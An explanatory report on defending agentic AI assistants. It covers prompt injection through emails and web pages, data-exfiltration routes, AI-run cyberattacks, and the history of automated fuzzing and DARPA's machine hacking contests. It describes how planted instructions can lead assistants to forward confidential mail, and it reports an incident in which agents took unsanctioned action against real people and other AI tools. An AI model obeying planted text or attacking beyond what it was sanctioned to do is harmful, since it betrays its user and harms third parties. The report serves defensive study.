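# Defending agentic assistants against attacks run by other AI systems

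## What is an agentic assistant, and how can another AI system attack it?

An agentic assistant is an AI system that works for a particular user or organization, can reach that user's data, and takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. It is built around a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Software around the model turns that text into actions, such as opening a web page, searching a folder or sending a message. Examples include the agent mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, Google's Gemini side panel in Chrome, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that exchanges messages with its owner through a messaging service the owner chooses.

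That access makes an assistant worth attacking. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed privilege escalation among the new risks when it published joint guidance on adopting agentic AI with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Privilege escalation means that a program gains rights nobody intended it to have. For most of the history of computer security, the attacker was a person with tools. An AI system can now do much of that person's work. It can write an attack, try it, read the result and try again, with little or no human help. Such a system, called an automated attacker, changes how much effort an attack takes and how often someone can repeat it.

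Suppose an assistant works for one employee of a mid-sized company. It reads her mail, calendar, files and any web page a task leads to, and it can send messages in her name. One morning she asks it to go through her unread mail and answer the meeting requests.

### Instructions and data in one stream

To carry out that request, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions and the employee's request into one text, in that order, then appends every email, file and page that the assistant opens. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

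Markers in the sequence show where each part comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking that developers want those markers to enforce. Standing instructions should take priority over the user's request, and the model should treat anything that comes in through a tool, such as the text of an email, only as information and never as instructions.

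The model's construction doesn't guarantee that ranking. If a stranger sends the employee an email containing a sentence addressed to her assistant, the model receives that sentence in the same stream as her own request and may act on it. This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user. An early paper on the danger, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023), explains that the attacker needs no direct access to the AI system, only a way to place text where the system is likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrates such attacks on Bing's chatbot, among other systems.

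The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls choosing it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a web form runs as a command in the site's database. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone coaxes a model into doing what its developer forbids. Companies that confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection because an embarrassing chatbot reply looks like the model vendor's problem, but the victim of prompt injection is the user.

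The database analogy describes the cause of prompt injection better than it describes the fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, so programmers could solve SQL injection at the root by passing the two separately. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only make successful attacks on a language model rarer and limit the damage.

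Ye and colleagues looked for the same gap inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role, then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. It still scored 85% when the researchers labeled the entire conversation as the user's words. The model's internal signal for who is speaking depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label.

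Ye and colleagues found the pattern in other models too, so the evidence doesn't rest on one chat about gardening. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where they showed the most.

Current models usually don't follow a plain command just because it appears in a stranger's email or on a web page. When Ye and colleagues hid such a command in a web page and asked agents to summarize the page, it worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one. A model might resist because it treats text from a web page as having no authority, in which case the wording wouldn't matter. Or it might resist because the text resembles attacks from its training, in which case a sufficiently unfamiliar wording would get through. Ye and colleagues think that present defenses depend mostly on this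 resemblance to known attacks. If they are right, an attacker that can produce and test new variants with little effort has an advantage. OpenAI already trains such an attacker to search its own products for weaknesses.

### Two routes to the data

Someone who wants the employee's data can mislead the model through something it reads, or attack the software around it: the browser, the connectors that link the assistant to her mailbox and calendar, or the computer on which everything runs. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) makes this distinction for OpenAI's own browser agent, where prompt injection adds to the older risks of user error and software flaws.

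An attacker needs only a place to put text that the model will read in order to mislead it. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages, and the example assistant reads nearly all of these. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a hypothetical case very close to the employee's morning. A user asks for draft replies to meeting requests, and one email, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions that the model can see but the user cannot. The instructions are to forward confidential mail to an outside address before writing the drafts, and the user notices nothing while waiting for them.

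A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability.

One example is from OpenClaw in early 2026. A vulnerability in the program let an exploit, in this case a malicious link, steal the access token that serves as the key to the assistant. The attack did not require the model to process any malicious text. The Hacker News, in *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), reported that the theft could give an attacker full control of the gateway through which OpenClaw operates, and that the vulnerability had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, fixed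 it. The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), covers every earlier version.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel. A browser extension with only basic permissions could take over the panel and use it to switch on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of websites and read files on the computer. The victim had to install the extension and then open the panel. Google had given the panel these abilities so that the assistant could do its job, and whoever controlled the panel gained them too. The same Gemini page in an ordinary browser tab had none of them. Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026.

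An assistant therefore adds a new route for attack, prompt injection, and widens the old one, software flaws. An attack can also combine them. Unit 42 warns that a web page could mislead an assistant into triggering privileged browser functions that the page could never reach by itself. The two routes still pose different problems for the defender, because Google could patch the flaw in the panel for everyone who updated, but if David C is right, no patch of that kind is possible for prompt injection.

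### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker who has misled the model can steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The example assistant has all three: it can open the employee's mail and files, anyone who knows her address can send text that it will read, and it can send messages. Without access to her data, it would have nothing for an attacker to steal. If it read only what she had written herself, an attacker could not get text to it, but it also could not handle her mail or read calendar invitations from other people. Willison considers the ability to send messages the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

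An assistant's ability to send data out is still hard to restrict completely. Taking away its permission to send mail would not be enough, because data can also leave through a request to a website, an image that loads from outside or a link that the user clicks. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* is a running record of such leaks. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email their own user without approval, and the way the mail program displayed those messages could pass data to an outsider. Anthropic had strictly limited the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could open, but in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in those limits and extracted a user's name, home city and employer, after which Anthropic closed it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in June 2026, limits outgoing connections to guard against such leaks.

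The three conditions cover only data theft through a misled model. An assistant that cannot send anything can still delete files or give its user a false summary. The conditions also do not cover attacks through flaws in the assistant's software, such as the OpenClaw flaw, which exposed the assistant's key whether or not the model had ever seen untrusted content.

### Who, or what, is attacking

People use the phrase "AI attack" for quite different situations, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

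In some cases the attacker is a person and AI is only the target. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed. Each email contained a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen credentials, along with hidden text meant for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that the recipient would open it. The attack relied on the recipient acting on the summary, so the assistant did not have to send out any data. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and nothing in Mascellino's account indicates that an AI system wrote or ran it.

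A person can also use AI as a tool against any kind of target. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Anthropic's models to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. That suggests most of these people still handled the live part of a break-in themselves. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify, all on one company's models, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

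In other attacks, an AI system carries out the operation while people supervise. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sample sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

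Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described, though Anthropic had chosen those cases because they were notable. The victims were mainly companies, government bodies and the people connected with them. The report mentions assistants in passing, listing prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals. These operations are good evidence that an AI system can run an attack, but much weaker evidence about attacks on assistants.

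An AI system may also attack without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and some of those actions targeted other people's AI coding tools.

The malicious email in the employee's mailbox could look the same in all four cases, even though the attackers differ. A person working alone may send one version and move on, while an automated attacker can keep revising it. A model provider can ban an account that misuses its models, but a ban won't stop a person who writes the email by hand. When no one ordered the attack, the operator is at fault for failing to contain the system, and there is no criminal to deter.

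### What the software record can add

Researchers have studied automated attacks on assistants for only a few years. There is a much longer public record of machines attacking and defending ordinary software, including contests and counts of the flaws that programs found and repaired. Part of that record applies directly to assistants because they run on software. A machine that gets better at finding browser exploits also gets better at reaching the employee's data, no matter how well the model resists planted instructions. The record also shows what happened when both attackers and defenders automated their work, including how long repairs took to reach users.

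The comparison has limits. A program crash gives both attacker and defender a fairly clear signal, and they can usually reproduce it. A language model may ignore a planted instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so a defender who sees an attack fail once can't conclude that it will keep failing.

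## What did fuzzing and the first machine-only hacking contest show?

Engineers automated the search for software flaws long before language models could write code. Fuzzing, one of their most successful methods, is crude. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program with generated inputs, which may be malformed. The aim is to find inputs that make the program fail.

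### How a fuzzer searches

Suppose an engineer wants to test the part of a browser that displays images. She gives the fuzzer a few ordinary image files, known as seeds. The fuzzer picks one at random, changes it in random places and runs the program on the altered file. Usually the program rejects the file or shows a slightly damaged picture, and the fuzzer tries another, often more than a thousand times a second.

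Blind changes like these rarely get past a program's early checks. A coverage-guided fuzzer therefore records which parts of the code run on each input. When an altered file reaches a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds that file to its seeds and alters it further. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that this feedback lets the fuzzer get gradually deeper into the code. Two widely used fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, work this way.

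A program might read a file only if it begins with four particular bytes. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so random guessing would need billions of tries. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads into new code, so the fuzzer can keep that file and search for the next byte, which takes hundreds or thousands of tries per byte. If the program compares all four at once, the fuzzer can't detect a partial match and has to guess all four together. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) report in *Mechanical Phish* that AFL struggled with checks of this kind. They combined it with symbolic execution, a slower technique that treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen path.

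Faulty code can run without visibly failing. For example, a program can read a few bytes past the end of a block of memory and keep running. Engineers therefore build the test version with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program when it does something forbidden.

A crash is a reliable sign that a fuzzer has found a bug, and it is easy to check because anyone can rerun the saved input and watch the program fail. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the false positive rate of Google's fuzzing service near zero and contrasts it with AI agents that scan code for vulnerabilities, which often report flaws that don't exist.

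Fuzzing finds only failures that the program or its sanitizers can detect. If a mail program shows one user another user's messages without crashing, an ordinary fuzzer will miss the flaw. Finding a crash also doesn't guarantee a working exploit. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study that ran Mayhem, a bug-finding tool from Carnegie Mellon University, on 37,391 programs from the Debian version of Linux. Mayhem found 2.6 million new crashes, which came from 13,875 new bugs, and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

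### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 as a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each project needs one or more fuzzing targets, small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Google's machines run the fuzzers and report failures to the project's maintainers. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. It had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities.

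In May 2025, the date of the latest published totals, Google's OSS-Fuzz repository listed more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the summary *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*. In August 2023, Google had reported 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs, also across 1,000 projects, in a description preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms. OSS-Fuzz was therefore still finding thousands of bugs in its ninth year, though the totals don't show how many were old flaws and how many came in with new code.

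These numbers count what Google found, not how safe the software became. Every report also creates work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In July 2026 Google began attaching patches written by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to some OSS-Fuzz reports. According to Kilian and Ingram, the system tests each patch before sending it, and Google engineers also review it during the trial phase.

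### What more machines buy

Fuzzing is mostly a matter of trying inputs, but an attacker who adds computers gets diminishing returns in new flaws. To test how the results grow with the number of machines, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines. Finding additional flaws in the same time took far more, and each new one could require doubling the number of machines again.

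The researchers simulated large fleets by recording ordinary runs and rescaling the clock, so that a flaw found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. The speed-up for known flaws therefore follows from this rescaling, while the increasing amount of computing needed to find new flaws also depends on how discoveries were spread out in the recorded runs. The rescaling assumes that machines share useful inputs instantly, which makes large fleets look better than they would be in practice.

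This happens because programs tend to have a few flaws that many inputs trigger and a great many that almost none do, so a fuzzer finds the easy ones quickly. If a random input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance of finding it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number found.

In a hypothetical program, the easiest flaw to find turns up once in a million random inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. One machine tries a million inputs a day.

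| Machines | Average wait for the fourth-easiest flaw | Flaws found in eight days, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 days | about 4 |
| 2 | 4 days | about 5 |
| 8 | 1 day | about 7 |
| 1,024 | 11 minutes | about 14 |

With 1,024 times as many machines, the searcher finds the fourth flaw 1,024 times sooner but finds only ten more flaws in the eight days.

Suppose a defender fuzzes this program for eight days on one machine and repairs every flaw found, and an attacker then runs the same fuzzer on the repaired version. Under the formula, an attacker with one machine can expect to find about one new flaw in eight days, because both searches are random and the defender will have missed something. An attacker with 100 machines can expect to find between six and seven in the same time. That is few flaws per machine, but an attacker may need only one, and in this example matching the defender's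 effort will often be enough to find it. The defender is better off in software where each doubling of effort yields much less than one flaw.

In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google finds no more flaws in a month on 25,000 machines, then moves to 2.5 million machines for another month and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines would find one at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because if a hundredfold increase brings five flaws, a doubling should bring about 0.75 on average.

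Three further conditions limit how far a defender can rely on this result. First, repairs have to reach users. A flaw that remains in an old copy of the software is still easy to find, and a larger fleet of machines finds it proportionally faster. Second, somebody has to have fuzzed the program already, because neglected software still has easy flaws for whoever starts first. Third, both sides have to use equally good fuzzers. In comments that Böhme and Falk reprint, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann points out that the difficulty of finding a flaw isn't fixed, and that better mutation and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude.

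AI has already changed some of that work by writing fuzzing targets. SC Media reports that Google used language models to extend fuzzing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. The new targets exposed 26 bugs that, according to Google, the older ones could not have. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities reported in 26 projects, most of them found by auditing OSS-Fuzz targets. One low-severity flaw had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for 25 years. It surfaced when the team repaired a broken target, which shows that years of fuzzing are reassuring only about the code the fuzzer reached.

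### A contest with no people in it

After a fuzzer finds a crash, people still have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it and then write a patch. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, wanted machines to do all of this work. Its Cyber Grand Challenge began in 2014 with over 100 teams and ended with seven finalists in Las Vegas. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The final started on August 4, 2016 and ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. An air gap kept the teams from reaching their machines.

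The contest followed the rules of capture the flag, a game in which security experts defend their own copies of a set of programs while attacking everyone else's. DARPA wrote 82 new flawed programs for the final, and about 15 were in play in most rounds. A system could patch a program, but its opponents received the patched version and could look for ways around the repair.

The contest ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA created for it. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as sending data. Linux has more than 300 system calls and DECREE had seven, so the teams had much less work to do in modeling how a program interacts with its surroundings. Using DECREE also meant that an attack program that escaped from the contest would have been useless against ordinary computers, according to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*. GrammaTech was part of the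 team that came second.

Fuzzing was also central to the systems. At least four of the seven teams used the fuzzer AFL, by GrammaTech's count. Brumley, whose company built the winning system, credits fuzzing with the final discovery of 67% of the bugs that system found. Symbolic execution found the other 33% and often guided the fuzzer to promising code first.

DARPA never published the full scoring rules in one place. A security researcher who writes as fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced them together from its documents and raw data. For each program in each round, a system received 100 points multiplied by three factors:

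- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program lost functions, slowed down or used more memory.
- Security was 2 if no opponent could exploit the program and fell toward 1 as opponents succeeded.
- Evaluation started at 1 and rose toward 2 as the system's own exploit worked against more opponents.

A system could earn at most 400 points per program per round. If it had no exploit of its own, a secure patch that halved a program's availability earned it 100 points (0.5 × 2 × 1 × 100). Leaving the program unpatched earned the same 100 points even if every opponent exploited it, and 200 if none did. A system also lost points for one round when it installed a patch. Brumley recalls that keeping the flawed original could be better if a patch slowed the program by more than 5%.

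### Mayhem's win

Mayhem, entered by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million. The table combines the official scores with fuzyll's estimate for a hypothetical system that never patched or attacked anything.

| System | Team | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Imaginary idle system | none | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
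| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The idle system would have come third, ahead of five research teams, and won $750,000. Its estimated score may be somewhat too high, because an exploit that failed against every patched opponent left no successful attack in the data, though it might have worked on a system that never patched. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built Mechanical Phish, ran a more pessimistic simulation in which, once anyone had exploited a program, the idle system lost points on it in every later round. The idle system still scored 255,678 and came third.

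Mayhem itself was nearly idle for much of the contest because a malfunction left it receiving data too slowly to act. According to fuzyll, it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, but Shoshitaishvili and colleagues place the failure in the middle of the contest. The round-by-round scores suggest that the malfunction began to affect Mayhem's score before round 66. In the last 58 of the 96 rounds, Mayhem never scored more than the idle system would have. It built its whole lead in the first 38 rounds and kept it by doing almost nothing while its rivals lost points through their own patches and to one another.

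Mechanical Phish lost the contest because it patched too much. The contest penalized downtime, so a patch was worth installing only when an attack was likely enough. Mechanical Phish's builders had considered patching a program only after their own system had exploited it, on the theory that rivals would find the same flaw at about the same time. But a few hours into the contest, the system was installing patches as soon as it had them, which was the other strategy they had prepared. In their later simulation, patching only after a successful exploit scored 271,506 points, enough for first place. Even attacking without ever patching would have scored 267,065.

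Attack was also difficult, and even Mechanical Phish, which produced exploits for more programs than any other system, did so for only 15 of the 82. Its builders blame errors in their code and a method that relied on a fixed list of techniques. Human attackers often bring a program into a suitable state before triggering the flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not plan such a sequence.

### Against human teams

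DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the contest, invited Mayhem to its annual capture-the-flag tournament for human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that anything but last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. It finished less than 2% behind the fourteenth-placed team, and Brumley reports that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

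The organizers had adopted the machine contest's format that year, so the setting can't explain Mayhem's loss. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) confirms that every program was built for DECREE, the system Mayhem was designed for. Brumley thinks people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was better at precise, exhaustive work. At one point a human team suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

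Shellphish had qualified for both events, so it let Mechanical Phish work alongside its human players. The system used the players' interactions with each program as seeds and reached code it hadn't reached by itself. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. Mayhem took on a similar role. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports that the US military and the internet company Cloudflare use it, and that ForAllSecure intends it to assist experts, not replace them.

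### From DECREE to real software

The Cyber Grand Challenge showed that full autonomy was possible. For nine hours, seven machines competed without human help, finding flaws in programs they had never seen, writing working exploits and installing patches against live opponents. The contest offered much less evidence that they did this well, since the winner earned 47% of the points theoretically available and a system that did nothing would have earned 45%.

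In 2016 it was still unclear how these results would carry over to a browser or a mail program. DARPA had planted the flaws, so there was always something to find. It also supplied recordings of normal use, which GrammaTech fed to its fuzzer as seeds. Developers whose software runs on other people's computers usually see far less of how it is used. Most of the programs were small compared with a browser, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work well enough on large or complex software. The contest also didn't test whether users would install a patch, because each system controlled its own copies of the programs. DARPA's next contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave the machines language models. It also replaced the custom programs with real open-source projects, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*.

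## How well did autonomous systems find and repair flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge?

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems. As in the first, people could not help the systems once a round had begun. This time the systems could use commercial language models, and they worked on software in everyday use, including the download tool curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and the PDF-reading library PDFBox. Assistants rely on code like this to fetch pages and open attachments.

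Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, dates the scored round to June 26, 2025. DARPA announced the results on August 8. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The systems could reach approved model providers and the resources they needed to run, but not the rest of the internet.

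### Tasks and points

The organizers took 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz, 14 in C and 10 in Java, and added some projects to OSS-Fuzz for the competition. They wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine a particular change to the code, and flaws in the older code didn't count.

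According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers set the points by how much developer time each kind of submission would save:

- A proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail, earned 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned 3 to 6.
- A correct verdict on a report from a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it, earned 0.5 to 1. Some of these reports were false.
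- A bundle, which linked a system's findings about the same flaw, earned up to 7 points or cost up to 7 if a link was wrong.

Proofs, patches and verdicts earned fewer points the later they were submitted, falling to half at the deadline. The organizers then multiplied the points for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points, while one that was right 50% of the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%. This penalty is lenient by the standards of a volunteer maintainer, who would have to read every wrong patch.

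Each system in the AI Cyber Challenge worked alone. Nobody exploited the flaws it left open, and its bad patches disrupted no running service. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, systems attacked one another's programs, and a patch that slowed a program down could lose more points than the flaw it closed. A system that did nothing would have come third in that contest, but would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge. The AI Cyber Challenge scores are therefore good evidence of how well the systems find and fix flaws, but weak evidence of how well they would defend a program under attack.

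### Results and costs

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, of which the autonomous systems found 77% and patched 61%. The contest's administrator later reviewed the count and revised it to 63, the number that Zhang and colleagues use. Under the revised count, the same results are 86% found and 68% patched.

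No single system did that well. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with a system called Atlantis. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third, winning $3 million and $1.5 million. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues and leaves out duplicate submissions. Its numbers of valid proofs and correct patches are calculated from the accuracy rates they report.

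| Team | Final score | Valid proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
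| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, counts any valid proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a success, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Carney also puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. The table has only 203 valid proofs and 99 correct patches, so DARPA's count probably includes repeats. Dividing total spending by the 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

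Teams that spent more didn't reliably score higher. The teams All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish each spent more than Trail of Bits or Theori but scored lower than both. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that the winner spent $263 per point, compared with $181 for its own system and $151 for Theori's.

The systems also found flaws in real software that the organizers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches, all for flaws in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues, working from the full contest database, later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Most of the flaws look modest in severity. Of the ten in C, two were buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers have often exploited. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or of space for nested function calls.

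### From suspicion to tested patch

Theori (2025) describes how its system, RoboDuck, handles a flaw from first suspicion to repair. Much of that work is discarding false alarms.

RoboDuck starts by collecting possible bugs. It runs the static analyzer Infer, though about 99.9% of Infer's reports are false in this setting. It asks language models to find bugs in the code, sometimes showing them one function at a time and sometimes several related files together. It also runs fuzzers at the same time. If the task concerns a change to the code, agents read the change, which produces far fewer false alarms.

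A task can produce tens of thousands of reports, so RoboDuck filters them in two stages. A language model first labels each report as likely or unlikely to be real, and the system uses the probability of each label as a score. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent that can browse the code then examines the top 20%, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the two stages would cost about $1,010, while having the agent examine every report would cost $5,000. However, the agent never examines real flaws that get low scores.

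For each remaining report, one agent tries to prove the flaw exists while another starts writing a patch. The proving agent must produce an input in the format the program reads, so RoboDuck first builds and tests a converter that handles the encoding. The agent can then specify only the values, such as a username and a password. Three language models attempt the proof in parallel. RoboDuck accepts an input as proof only if the program crashes when run on it, and it stops the other attempts after the first success.

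RoboDuck then runs the proof against the patched program. If the program still fails, the patching agent starts again, and its next patch has to pass that test too. If RoboDuck has no proof after 45 minutes, it can submit a patch without one, provided its earlier patches have done well enough.

Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches submitted without a proof. Team Atlanta's own system, Atlantis, could also write such patches, but the team decided against it after long debate and internal tests. Of Theori's 63 patches, 43 were wrong, and the penalty dropped it behind Trail of Bits and cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks, probably because Theori's system, RoboDuck, generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The low accuracy is therefore poor evidence against patching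 without a proof.

### How language models and fuzzers helped each other

Fuzzers struggle when a program accepts only inputs in a strict format. A language model can often work out the format by reading the code. Six of the seven teams had models create starting inputs for their fuzzers, usually by writing a short program to generate them. When a fuzzer got stuck, some teams also had a language-model agent look for large parts of the code that the fuzzer had never reached and write inputs to reach them. Theori found that these inputs often reached new code even when the fuzzer had started from a large collection of inputs and had stopped making progress.

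Five teams also gave their fuzzers the inputs that agents had written while trying to prove a flaw, including the ones that failed. A failed input may reach the faulty code with one value slightly wrong, and a fuzzer can try nearby values quickly. Theori's fuzzer sometimes turned such an input into a crash before the agent did.

In three systems, the fuzzer also passed information to the agent. For example, the fuzzer might find an input that reached a suspicious line without triggering the flaw, and the agent would then work from that input. In 2016, Mechanical Phish reached new code by building on inputs from its human teammates. Language models filled the teammates' role in these systems.

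### What simpler tools could do

Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzers on the same 63 flaws to see how much the contest systems had added. They ran the fuzzers in parallel, repeated the experiment three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzers found 34 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Most of the C flaws corrupt memory or read the wrong part of it, which sanitizers are good at detecting. Many of the Java flaws let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, run a command or make a server contact an address the attacker chooses. Random changes to an input rarely trigger flaws like these, yet such flaws could expose an assistant user's files.

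Together, the seven systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models. Their clearest evidence is All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to plain fuzzing and found several of these flaws. The models could handle compressed data, encoded text and complicated file formats. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the system which code had changed, which gave the models a strong hint about where to look. An attacker can get the same hint from any open-source project that develops its code in public.

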